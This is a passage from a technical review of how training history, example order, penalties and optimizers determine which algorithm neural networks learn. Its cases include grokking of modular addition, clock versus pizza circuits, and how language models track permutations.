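If this account is right, a network that has only memorized should already contain much of the general solution. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) tested this with networks of 256 ReLU neurons that learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table. These networks have separate weights for the two inputs, so seeing a pair in one order does not automatically give them the answer in the other order.

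Swaroop took the strongest frequency in each neuron and the phases of its input and output weights, and discarded everything else. He then built a new network from perfect waves with those frequencies and phases, all of the same size. The input waves were square, because in the trained networks most input weights were close to one of two values. In some runs, Swaroop also replaced a share of the training labels with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs over 15 seeds:

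| Network | As trained | Rebuilt from its waves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, just after memorizing | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, just after memorizing | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong labels, at the end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The 95.8% figure comes from networks that never generalized, because too many of their labels were wrong. The relevant figure for ordinary grokking is 85.2%. When those networks still got essentially every held-out pair wrong, their frequencies and phases were already good enough to answer most of the pairs correctly.

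The same procedure applied to random weights gives about 1%, no better than guessing. The usable structure therefore forms between the start of training and the end of memorization. The starting weights may favour certain frequencies, but they do not contain a working solution that the procedure can recover.

The rebuilding also makes some of the changes that grokking would otherwise make, since it removes all the remnants and makes every wave the same size. When Swaroop kept the trained networks' own wave sizes and biases (constants added to each neuron's input), accuracy just after memorization was between 37% and 63%, depending on the share of wrong labels. Grokking therefore has to correct the balance between neurons as well as clean up their waves.

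Whether the structure ever takes over also depends on weight decay. Wang and colleagues found that when 10% of the labels were wrong, a network without weight decay memorized everything and failed on the test pairs. A network with a suitable amount of weight decay generalized and stopped reproducing the wrong labels.

### Breaking a tie and overcoming a disadvantage

Ding and colleagues' experiments show that starting weights influence which version of a solution a network learns. But the symmetry of the addition table makes the individual frequencies equally good, so a small initial advantage can determine which frequencies survive. The experiments don't show that such an advantage could make a network keep a worse solution when a better one is available.

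Attempts to train a network with one circle suggest that a large head start often does not last. One frequency had all the signal at the start, but training brought others back because a single circle performed poorly. This evidence is limited, since the network could easily add circles. A large head start might have more lasting effects if the network had to get worse before it could reach a better solution.

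These experiments also leave open whether starting weights can determine whether a network learns the clock or the pizza. Ding and colleagues compared frequencies but did not sort their networks by algorithm. The lottery theory predicts which frequency each neuron will use, given an architecture and a type of neuron. A direct test would fix the attention rate near Zhong and colleagues' boundary between clocks and pizzas, train many networks from different starting weights, and classify them by algorithm.

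Whichever frequencies survive, networks that have learned the whole table give the same answers and differ only in their logits and internal workings.

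## Changing what the network learned earlier

A network's starting weights can come from training on another task instead of random initialization. That training can build far more structure into them than the slight lead one frequency has over another in a random embedding. It might only make the network learn the new task faster. It might start the network close to one solution, which further training could still replace with another. Or it might lead the network to a final solution it would not have reached otherwise, and which more training does not undo. Only this third effect makes the final network path-dependent. Learning curves are not enough to detect it, because they can change without any change in the solution.

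Language models that keep track of shuffled objects are the clearest case. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that these models learn one of two mechanisms, and that training them on a different task first can change which one they learn.

### Two ways to track shuffled objects

A model reads a sequence of permutations and, after each one, has to give the arrangement that results from all of them so far. Li and colleagues used sets of three objects, which have six possible arrangements, and sets of five. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and trained on 90% of them. Their models came from GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformer language models. The basic setup used a Pythia model already trained to predict ordinary text.

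If three objects start in the order ABC, a permutation of them is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise.

| Move | Effect | Arrangement afterwards | Parity of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two objects | BAC | Odd |
| 2 | Swap the last two objects | BCA | Odd |
| 3 | Put the first object last | CAB | Even |
| 4 | Swap the first two objects | ACB | Odd |

Li and colleagues found no sign that models work through the table row by row. Doing so at one move per layer would also use up a model's layers long before the hundredth move.

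The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves first. Moves 1 and 2 together put the first object last, and moves 3 and 4 together swap the two outer objects. Applying these two combined moves in order turns ABC into BCA and then into ACB, the right answer. Each layer doubles the number of moves that a combined move covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

The parity-associative algorithm starts by counting the odd moves. There are three in the example, so the final arrangement must be odd, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA. The order of the moves does not affect the count, so a model can find the parity of a long sequence in a few layers. To choose among the remaining candidates, the model combines neighbouring moves in much the same way as the associative algorithm. For example, if A is in first place, the arrangement must be ACB.

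In models that used this second algorithm on three objects, the internal representations of the six arrangements formed a triangular prism. The three even arrangements were at the corners of one triangle and the three odd ones at the corners of the other. The pairing of even arrangements with the odd ones opposite them varied between models, so the algorithm has variants, just as clocks can have different frequencies.

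### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small linear classifiers, to read either the final arrangement or its parity from a single layer of the model. In both kinds of model, the arrangement was readable for longer sequences at deeper layers, as expected if each layer combines neighbouring moves. Parity was readable from early layers in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models. At around the second layer of the parity-associative models, the probe gave the correct arrangement of three objects a probability of about one third, which is the best possible guess for a model that has worked out only the parity.

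A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested the models by patching. They ran the model on one of two sequences that differed only in the first move. At a chosen layer, they replaced its internal values at every position up to some point with those from the other sequence. If the model then gave the other sequence's answer, it was using values from those positions.

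In associative models, the number of positions that had to be overwritten grew exponentially with depth, because information about early moves had already travelled to later positions. The same was true of parity-associative models when the two sequences ended with the same parity. When the parities differed, patching part of the sequence after the early layers could correct the rest of the answer but not its parity.

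The parity-associative models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd moves. In one three-object parity-associative model, the strongest of these heads attended significantly more to odd moves at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a three-object associative model, no head did so at more than 3% of the lengths.

Probing and patching always put a given model in the same group. Li and colleagues caution that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that shows them may be doing something more complicated than the idealized algorithm.

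The mechanisms also differ on long sequences, where associative models are generally more accurate than parity-associative ones. Both kinds are accurate up to roughly the length they trained on, and then accuracy falls steeply. In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full arrangement drops below 98% at the same length, while in parity-associative models the parity stays accurate at longer lengths than the arrangement does. Associative models also tend to train faster and reach a lower loss. Clocks and pizzas that have learned the whole addition table cannot differ in accuracy like this.

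### What tips a model towards one mechanism

Chance partly determines which algorithm a model learns. Runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end with different algorithms, and Li and colleagues tried up to 12 orders. Model size had little effect. Architecture and earlier training mattered most, and the effect of each depended on the other. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had already trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm after training on text and the parity-associative algorithm when they started from random weights.

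Training on text changes so much in a network that this comparison cannot identify the cause. Li and colleagues therefore designed small intermediate tasks and ran them before the three-object task:

| Earlier training | Mechanism learned afterwards |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next token in documents with topics, from random weights | Always associative |
| Predicting the next token in random sequences | Same mixture as without this stage |
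| Predicting parity, from random weights | Parity-associative |
| Predicting parity, in a Pythia already trained on text | Consistently parity-associative, where it had been associative |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because one additional stage reversed the result while the architecture, the final task and the text training stayed the same. The control with random sequences shows that extra training steps on the same tokens are not enough to change which algorithm the network learns.

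It is less clear why the topic documents favoured the associative algorithm, because a model can predict them from how often each token occurs, without composing any permutations. Each document was a list of 100 permutations drawn from a mixture of four topics, each of which produced certain permutations more often. One topic produced the same permutation 94% of the time. A second set of topics had the same effect, so the result was not peculiar to the first set.

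An extra objective during the main task worked as well as a separate first stage. Li and colleagues attached a linear classifier to an early layer, such as the third, and added a loss that trained the model to make parity readable there. The models consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm. When the classifier also had to recover the current permutation, the models typically generalized better. The extra loss acts during the main task rather than before it, so its success suggests that parity training works by making parity available in the early layers, whenever that happens.

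Unlike some other changes in training history, starting with short sequences made little difference to which algorithm the models learned. Li and colleagues had expected it to favour the associative algorithm, because parity should be less useful on short sequences. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, the first 50 and finally all 100. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one, which is close to the usual split. After the 25-permutation stage, all five were perfect at that length, but only the associative models could already handle 50.

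A model's mechanism can be identified early in training. Associative models improve on parity and arrangement together, while parity-associative models first learn parity for the whole sequence and then the arrangement. Li and colleagues used this difference to classify the models in their steering experiments after 10,000 steps, about 7% of a full 20-epoch run at their settings. The experiments therefore establish that earlier training changes which mechanism a model adopts, but they are weaker evidence that a steered model would keep that mechanism through much longer training.

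### How long a partial solution can last

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, later found that a parity-based solution can be very persistent on similar tasks. They trained small networks from random weights to track permutations of several objects. Four objects have 24 possible arrangements, 12 of each parity. On this task, they trained a four-layer network, similar in design to Pythia, for five million updates. By the end, it could reliably give the exact arrangement for only the first nine moves. From the 17th move to the 100th, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, the exact arrangement was right 8.28% of the time, about the one in 12 expected from guessing among arrangements of that parity. The network had in effect learned only the first half of the parity-associative algorithm.

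Zhang and Li suggest that more training helped so little because the effects of different training sequences largely cancel. Each sequence pushes the network towards one of the 12 arrangements that share its parity, but different sequences push it towards different arrangements. At the 40th move, their combined effect in nine networks was between 0.8% and 3.3% of what it would have been if they had all pushed in the same direction. The networks still could not track longer sequences exactly when the training signal was altered directly, so Zhang and Li leave open whether the cancellation is what limits them.

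Three recurrent networks got stuck at the same partial solution, parity, for 450 to 1,100 updates, then learned to track the exact arrangement with at least 99% accuracy. Zhang and Li do not attribute the contrast to architecture alone, because the training schedules also differed.

None of these networks had trained on another task first, but the results show that a network can stay in a poor solution even after much more training. If earlier training puts a network into such a solution, the effect could last.

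### Carrying an embedding into a larger network

Earlier learning has also affected modular addition, though the evidence there concerns speed. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), Xu, Ni and colleagues transferred the embedding of a small network to a larger one, a method they call GrokTransfer. They train the small network until it has begun to generalize, then discard everything except its embedding table, A. The larger network starts with the embedding

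E = A · B

where B is a random matrix that converts the small network's lists of numbers to the length the larger network needs. Both A and B remain trainable, and all the other weights in the larger network start at random.

In one experiment on addition modulo 113, Xu and colleagues trained a small network without attention until it reached 30% accuracy on held-out pairs, then transferred its embedding to a larger network that had eight layers with attention. This took 74 seconds in total, including 3 seconds to train the small network, compared with 393 seconds to train the larger network from scratch. The long delay between memorizing and generalizing almost disappeared.

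Building a good embedding may account for much of the usual delay. When Xu and colleagues gave a network ready-made waves as its embedding, it learned the training pairs and the held-out pairs at the same time. It grokked instead when each number was a separate symbol or when the embedding came from an OpenAI text model. When they transferred the embedding from the small network before that network had grokked, the larger network generalized late or poorly.

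The larger network probably also inherits the small network's frequencies. Multiplying by B stretches and mixes the circles in A, but it cannot add a frequency that A lacks. Any frequency that has faded from the small network's embedding therefore also starts out faint in the larger network's. Ding and colleagues found that such frequencies rarely survive, though they sometimes recover. The main GrokTransfer experiments measure accuracy and training time, so they do not establish which frequencies the larger network ended with, or whether it learned a clock or a pizza.

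A network that starts from a weaker network's embedding can still outperform the weaker network. Xu and colleagues proved this for a simpler task, in which the answer depends on whether two of the inputs have the same sign and the other inputs are noise. A network with three neurons cannot exceed 75% accuracy on this task. Under the theorem's assumptions, a wider network that starts from the three-neuron network's embedding generalizes almost perfectly after a single training step. The embedding already separates the signal from the noise, and the additional neurons let the wider network compute whether the signs match.

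Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, also sped up grokking by transferring parts of a network between arithmetic operations. But earlier learning can hinder later learning if the network cannot revise it. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks had difficulty learning subtraction when only the embedding and output weights could change and the rest stayed frozen after earlier training. This happened even when the frozen part came from a network that had already learned subtraction. This may be because the frozen neurons work only with the circles they developed alongside, which a new embedding has to reproduce.

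A large difference in learning speed is weak evidence that the final solutions differ. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily, and found that both represented the numbers as waves.

### Changing the order of the examples

The order in which a network sees its examples can also determine which frequency it learns. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on addition modulo 9973 with 300,000 pairs, or 0.3% of the table. In one condition, LeDoux sorted the pairs by the first input's remainder after division by 99 and repeated this order in every epoch. The strongest frequency in the embedding was 101 for all six seeds, even though each had different starting weights and training pairs. This frequency comes from the sorting, since 9973 divided by 99 is about 101.

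In Ding and colleagues' networks, the starting weights determined which frequencies survived, but here a consistent order overrode the starting weights. This is compatible with the symmetry of the addition table, because renumbering the tokens also changes which pairs are adjacent in the sorted order.

The order of the pairs affected whether the network generalized within the time available. In the main comparison, the network with sorted pairs reached 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs after 487 epochs. With the same random order every epoch, this took 659 epochs, and the first frequency to dominate was 2205. With a new random order each epoch, which is the usual practice, accuracy was 0.3% after 5,000 epochs, though LeDoux ran this condition with only one seed. In a preliminary test with a smaller modulus and a much larger share of the table, keeping the order fixed made learning only about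 20% faster.

Frequency 101 was already the strongest by the third epoch, which suggests that the order matters most early on. But LeDoux kept each order throughout training. To test whether the choice of frequency lasts, an experimenter would have to switch to ordinary shuffling after a few epochs, ideally with enough data for the network to generalize either way.

The order of training can also determine whether a network handles two tasks with one circuit or two. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. Four solved examples showed which one to copy. The two tasks were equally common throughout balanced training, while imbalanced training began with 90% of sequences requiring the last symbol and steadily lowered that share to 50%.

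All 100 seeds generalized with imbalanced training, but only 22 of 100 did with balanced training. Bruijns and colleagues then compared the circuits of the networks that had generalized, by disabling attention in the second layer:

| Training | Accuracy at copying the first symbol | Accuracy at copying the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

The balanced networks needed this attention layer for both tasks. The imbalanced networks needed it only to copy the first symbol, and copied the last one mainly through the hidden neurons. Patching experiments led to the same conclusion.

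These networks behaved alike on the original tasks but responded differently to later training. When Bruijns and colleagues trained them to refuse one of the two tasks, balanced networks also began to refuse the other, especially early in this stage, while imbalanced networks rarely did. The two groups had differed in the mix of tasks as well as the order. Averaged over training, about 70% of the imbalanced networks' sequences required copying the last symbol, compared with 50% for the balanced networks.

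Their second experiment came closer to isolating order. The networks learned to write short profiles of people, subject to rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Throughout balanced training, 40% of the profiles broke a rule. In imbalanced training, the share rose from 5% to 80%, so both groups saw about the same number of rule-breaking profiles in total. Both groups then trained on profiles that followed every rule. Afterwards, neither group broke the rules much when writing freely. But when a prompt was designed to trigger a particular rule, the balanced networks gave a higher probability to answers that broke it than the imbalanced networks did. The earlier order therefore still had an effect after the final stage of training.

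### Testing whether the effect wears off

Further training on identical data can show whether an effect is lasting or temporary. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on networks of 32 hidden neurons that sorted insects into two classes. Each insect had three features with two possible values each, which makes eight insects, and the networks received each feature as a number. A rule based on one feature gave the right class for six of the insects, and the other two were exceptions.

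Some networks started with only the insects that followed the rule and met the exceptions gradually. Others saw many exceptions early and none at the end. A third group saw a constant mixture. After 240 trials, networks that had started with the rule were 6.3 percentage points more accurate on the exceptions than those with the constant mixture. Rubruck and colleagues then gave every network another 48 trials with the same mixture, and the advantage shrank to 4.0 points. The networks that had started with many exceptions had been much less accurate on them, but this disadvantage vanished because it had come from what those networks had seen most recently.

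In another experiment, Rubruck and colleagues varied an earlier task. Half of the networks first learned a rule that depended on one feature, and the rest learned an XOR rule, in which the class depends on whether two features match. The participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the hidden neurons used to represent the eight insects, was 1.09 after the one-feature rule and 2.93 after XOR, so the simpler task had made the representation almost one-dimensional.

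All the networks then learned the task with exceptions. With a constant mixture, those that had started with the one-feature rule reached 70.8% accuracy on the exceptions, compared with 73.8% for those that had started with XOR, so the large difference in representations led to only a small difference in accuracy. The earlier task had more influence on how much it helped to introduce the exceptions gradually, which raised accuracy on them by 5.1 points after the one-feature rule and by 1.8 points after XOR. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden neurons at their random starting weights, this benefit no longer depended on the earlier task, which is good evidence that the representations were responsible. An experiment with 1,027 people found a similar pattern.

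### The missing experiment on clocks and pizzas

No published experiment appears to have first trained a network on another task, or at another attention rate, and then checked whether it learned the clock or the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate between networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared networks that had either constant or learned attention throughout training.

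A direct test would be to train networks with constant attention until they learn the pizza algorithm, then switch them to fully learned attention and continue training. A comparison group of the same width would use fully learned attention from the start. If the first group gradually switched to the clock algorithm, the earlier training would have changed only their starting point. If they kept the pizza algorithm while the comparison group learned the clock algorithm, the final algorithm would depend on training history.

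Lowering the attention rate until attention is constant would be less informative than raising it. A clock needs attention to multiply its inputs, so constant attention would break it regardless of what the network had learned before. Raising the rate leaves the pizza working and makes another solution available.

The second stage would have to be long, because a network that already answers every question correctly has a loss close to zero, and weight decay may be the only thing still changing its weights. A pizza algorithm that survived a few thousand steps might still be changing slowly. Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern fade under learned attention, but in a single network that had not yet finished learning. Experimenters would also need to examine the geometry of the hidden neurons' inputs, since Zhong and colleagues' two measures do not always distinguish the architectures.

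## Changing the learning rule or adding a preference

The training data do not determine which solution a network finds, so an experimenter can try to influence the outcome by adding a preference to training. A penalty on the weights, such as weight decay, penalizes some solutions more than others. An extra task in the objective trains the network to do something besides give the right answers. The learning rule, which converts a network's errors into changes to its weights, can also favour some solutions even when the objective stays the same.

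A learning rule has two parts. Credit assignment computes each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss, usually by backpropagation. The optimizer then determines how far each weight moves. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

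*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce, not only for speed. One optimizer they discuss multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. Weights near zero then barely move, so training relies on weights that are already large, and most others stay close to zero. In their view, no ordinary penalty added to the loss would have exactly the same effect.

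Any of these preferences may change which solution a network reaches, or may only make the network reach one sooner or more often.

### Penalties on the weights

Two penalties can select different solutions to the same problem. Suppose the data require only that 2x + y = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares, which weight decay favours, is x = 0.8 and y = 0.4. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which an L1 penalty favours, is x = 1 and y = 0. An L1 penalty tends to set numbers to exactly zero.

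Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, showed this effect on a larger scale. They trained a linear model to recover a list of 100 numbers, 95 of them zero, from 30 measurements. With the L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and recovered the list much later, as in grokking. With weight decay alone, it settled on a wrong list that also fitted the measurements, and further training did not correct it.

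On addition modulo 97, by contrast, networks generalized with L1, with weight decay and with a penalty on the nuclear norm. The main difference was the delay before generalization, which grew as the penalty became weaker. Notsawo and colleagues' theory predicts that halving either the penalty's strength or the learning rate roughly doubles this delay. With L1, the sum of squared weights rose while the network generalized, so grokking does not require that sum to fall. These results concern accuracy and norms, and the networks may still have differed in their frequencies or algorithms.

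*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tests a penalty on network complexity. Networks trained with the penalty grokked and ended up simpler, by the paper's own measure, than those trained with weight decay alone. The penalty therefore changed the final weights, but a complexity score does not identify the algorithm those weights compute.

### Equal credit for every neuron

Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule while keeping the data, starting weights and loss the same. Their networks add modulo 31 and have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each. They train on 60% of the 961 possible pairs. The standard learning rule is backpropagation with Adam and weight decay.

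A neuron's credit is the size of the gradient for its incoming weights. Standard training gives neurons very unequal credit. Credit equalization moves every neuron's credit towards the layer's average before the gradients reach Adam:

new gradient of neuron j = (gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖) · ((1 − β)‖gⱼ‖ + βḡ)

Here gⱼ is the original gradient, ‖gⱼ‖ is its size, ḡ is the average size in the layer, and β is the strength of the equalization, from 0 to 1. The direction of each gradient stays the same. If four neurons have gradient sizes of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 1.5. At β = 0.5 the sizes become 2.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, and at β = 1 all four are 1.5. Sager and colleagues applied this equalization to the first hidden layer.

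To measure how many neurons the circuit uses, they took the norm aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated what they call circuit participation:

participation ratio = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n Σ aⱼ²)

where n is the number of neurons in the layer. The ratio is 1 if all the norms are equal and 1/n if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. For four neurons with norms of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 6² / (4 × 12) = 0.75. Multiplying the ratio by n gives the effective number of neurons, which is 3 in this example.

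Standard training produced a circuit participation of about 0.60, or 154 effective neurons out of 256, and left about 84 neurons with almost no outgoing weight. Participation varied little between seeds. Full credit equalization raised it to 0.99, or 254 effective neurons, but accuracy on the held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, or from about one error in 384 pairs to about nine. In layers of 2,048 neurons, both methods reached 99.8% accuracy, although their circuits differed even more, with 332 effective neurons under standard training and 2,046 under equalization.

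The contrast is smaller when measured by each neuron's effect on the output. Sager and colleagues removed each neuron in turn and recorded how much the correct answer's logit changed. With equalization, the participation ratio of these changes rose from 0.42 to 0.80. Equalization therefore spread the computation over many more neurons, but not as evenly as it spread the outgoing weights.

### How weight decay makes the circuit small

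The study's standard learning rule adds the weight decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the sum. If a neuron's gradient is small, the sum is mostly weight decay, and Adam still turns it into a full-sized step. That step mainly shrinks the neuron's weights, and the neuron falls out of use.

Sager and colleagues tested this explanation by varying which terms they rescaled. When they rescaled only each neuron's weight decay, circuit participation again reached 0.99. It stayed at 0.57 when they rescaled both the gradients and weight decay, which kept the ratio between them unchanged. The learning rule changed the circuit by changing how strongly weight decay acted on each neuron, so the effects of a learning rule and a penalty cannot always be separated.

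The small circuits are therefore not typical of all networks that learn modular addition. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, gave a circuit participation of 0.91 without equalization. In a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, also trained with AdamW, the figure was about 0.96 with or without equalization. The same mechanism appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters. With Adam and standard weight decay, 24% of its hidden neurons were nearly unused. That share fell to 1.3% when Sager and colleagues balanced the decay for each neuron, and it was 0.9% with AdamW.

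The learning rule can also determine how much the starting weights matter. In a simplified linear model, ordinary gradient descent makes each unit grow in proportion to its size, while equalization makes all units grow by the same amount. Suppose two units start with weights of 0.01 and 0.02, and the smaller one grows to 0.50. The larger one grows to 1.00 under ordinary gradient descent, so it is still twice as large, but only to 0.51 under equalization, which leaves the two nearly equal.

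### Eight other optimizers

Sager and colleagues also replaced Adam with eight other optimizers. All of them grokked:

| Optimizer | Delay before generalization (epochs) | Circuit participation |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (standard) | 1,300–1,550 | 0.595 |
| LARS | 500–650 | 0.613 |
| Lion | 650–700 | 0.535 |
| RMSProp | 1,200–1,350 | 0.470 |
| Adafactor | 1,200–1,350 | 0.518 |
| LAMB | 2,150–2,400 | 0.543 |
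| Muon | 7,450–7,800 | 0.524 |
| Shampoo | 12,200–13,100 | 0.555 |
| Nero | 4,450–7,000 | 0.986 |

Seven of the eight optimizers produced circuits about as small as Adam's, even though the slowest took roughly 20 times as long as the fastest to generalize. These delays are not a general ranking of the optimizers' speed, because Sager and colleagues ran most of them at a single learning rate without tuning it for each one.

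Nero, the exception, rescales each neuron's gradient separately, while other optimizers rescale single weights, whole layers or whole matrices. In a separate experiment with credit equalization, circuit participation stayed near 0.60 when groups of eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor. It rose to 0.75 when pairs of neurons shared one, and to 0.99 when every neuron had its own.

But Nero also ran without weight decay, so it is unclear from the table which difference enlarged its circuit. Adam-mini, which also rescales neuron by neuron, ran with weight decay and rescaled the decay too. Its circuit participation was only 0.586, which fits the explanation that the ratio of gradient to weight decay is what matters.

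### The same algorithm in a larger circuit

Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, so the steering changed the circuit's size but not the algorithm. Sager and colleagues fitted the logits of both the standard and the equalized networks with waves in a + b − c, where c is the candidate answer. The fitted formula alone gave the correct answer for every held-out pair. It explained only 57% of the variance in the standard networks' logits and 42% in the equalized networks', but the unexplained part had little in common between seeds, so it is probably not a second algorithm.

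The equalized networks did rely on more frequencies. With only the six strongest of the 15 frequencies left in the input weights, accuracy on the held-out pairs was 86% for standard networks and 69% for equalized networks.

None of the networks showed the pizza's pattern, but this is weak evidence about whether a learning rule could select the pizza algorithm. The networks receive concatenated inputs, and Zhong and colleagues had already found clock-like logits with that design, so the architecture made a pizza unlikely under any learning rule. A better test would vary the learning rule in networks whose attention rate is near the boundary between clocks and pizzas.

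The learning rule had a larger effect on whether networks generalized at all. Under four of the rules that Sager and colleagues tried, networks fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on the rest for 15,000 epochs. One of these, an artificial rule, added a large component unrelated to the gradient to every update, always in nearly the same direction. When that direction was instead random at each step, the networks grokked. Sager and colleagues suggest that a push in a constant direction can sustain weights that weight decay would otherwise remove.

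Optimizers may also affect a network's answers when the data constrain them less. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series, the choice of optimizer can determine which function a network learns, even when test errors are statistically indistinguishable.

### Surviving damage or learning something new

Small and large circuits give nearly the same answers, but they respond differently to damage and further training. Sager and colleagues compared them by deleting neurons and by retraining the networks on other operations:

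| Test | Small circuit | Large circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most important first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The large circuit depends less on any single neuron. The small one is easier to compress, because many of its neurons contribute almost nothing.

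Those nearly unused neurons also help with subtraction, which uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. A network starting from random weights needed 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so earlier training on addition helped only the small circuit. The small circuit learned subtraction in 652 epochs, but needed 1,204 when Sager and colleagues first deleted its nearly unused neurons. The deletion removed about two thirds of the small circuit's advantage. On multiplication, which does not share addition's frequencies, both circuits were slower than a network starting from random weights, which took 1,200 epochs.

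### Switching rules after grokking

To find out whether a circuit keeps its size when the learning rule changes, Sager and colleagues trained networks with one rule for 20,000 epochs, long past grokking. They then continued for another 30,000 epochs, with either the same rule or the other one:

| First rule | Second rule | Participation before | Participation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.613 | 0.610 |
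| Standard | Equalized | 0.613 | 0.991 |
| Equalized | Equalized | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Equalized | Standard | 0.990 | 0.722, still falling |

After the switch to equalization, the new rule determined the outcome regardless of the network's earlier training, at least for the outgoing weights. In a more detailed run, circuit participation passed 0.95 within 300 epochs and ended at the level it would have reached with equalization throughout. Accuracy stayed high.

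Switching back to the standard rule worked much more slowly. Networks that use the standard rule from the start shrink their circuits within about 1,500 epochs, but the switched networks were only about 70% of the way there after 30,000. They were still changing when the experiment ended, so their earlier training may have delayed the final result without changing it.

Retraining results suggest that training with the standard rule also continued to affect networks after they switched to equalization. Networks that had switched needed 1,052 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 608 for those that kept the standard rule and about 1,540 for those that had used equalization from the start. The effects of removing single neurons were also less evenly spread in the switched networks, with a participation ratio of 0.72 compared with about 0.80, and the ratio barely changed over the last 20,000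 epochs. This comparison combines separate experiments with different lengths of training, so it is only suggestive.

The switching experiment measured the size of the circuit. A network could switch to using all its neurons and still keep the frequencies that its initial weights favoured.

### Adding an easier task

An extra task can make a hard problem learnable. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sum as many as 128 numbers modulo q. The difficulty comes mostly from how often the total wraps around. For example, if eight numbers add up to 110, the total modulo 31 is 17, after three wraps. With a modulus four times as large, 124, the total doesn't wrap and the answer is 110.

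One training method replaces the usual label with the sum modulo Kq for a random share of the training examples, typically 10% to 40%. Here q is the original modulus and K is a whole number such as 4. The inputs stay the same, and the test uses only the original modulus. On sums of 16 numbers modulo 97, with a million training examples, this method reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 1.1% for an earlier method that makes training easier by filling many of the inputs with zeros.

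The experimenters also gave the network each number as a point on a circle instead of a separate symbol. With 16 numbers modulo 257 and 100,000 examples, accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 11.8% for the earlier method. This encoding supplies the circle, at frequency 1, so the network does not have to develop one.

The extra modulus clearly made the networks more likely to find a solution from limited data. Kikuchi and colleagues judged the networks by their accuracy, so the results don't show whether the extra modulus also changed the algorithm.

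### Training towards a chosen algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes an extra training objective that targets the network's internal computation. The experimenter writes an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps and assigns each step to particular neurons. During training, those neurons' values on one input replace their values on another. The loss penalizes any difference between the network's output and the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

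In a small example, a network already computed logical AND correctly but matched the chosen algorithm on only 81.25% of replacements. One training update with the extra objective raised the match to 100%, changing how the network computed its answers while keeping them correct.

No published study appears to have used such an objective, or any penalty, to select the clock or the pizza algorithm. In the closest case, Li and colleagues added a loss to steer language models towards tracking permutations with a parity-based method.

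An objective for the clock algorithm could assign some neurons to represent the point at the summed angle, while one for the pizza algorithm could assign them to represent the midpoint. The two objectives would differ most for opposite tokens. On a twelve-hour clock face, 4 + 10 and 1 + 7 both have their midpoint at the center, so exchanging their midpoints should not change either answer. Replacing the summed angle of 4 + 10 with that of 1 + 7 should change the answer from 2 to 8.

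A penalty on the logits alone would be less reliable. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied doubled angles as the pizza algorithm does, but its logits looked much like those of the clock algorithm. Training could therefore reduce such a penalty by adjusting the logits without changing the computation that produces them.

### Learned activation functions

A neuron's activation function, such as ReLU, converts the weighted sum of its inputs into its output. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions that suit particular tasks. This changes the architecture, but the search builds in a preference for solutions that generalize.

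The activation function consisted of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's results on examples outside its training set. Each round used new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would also work in later training runs.

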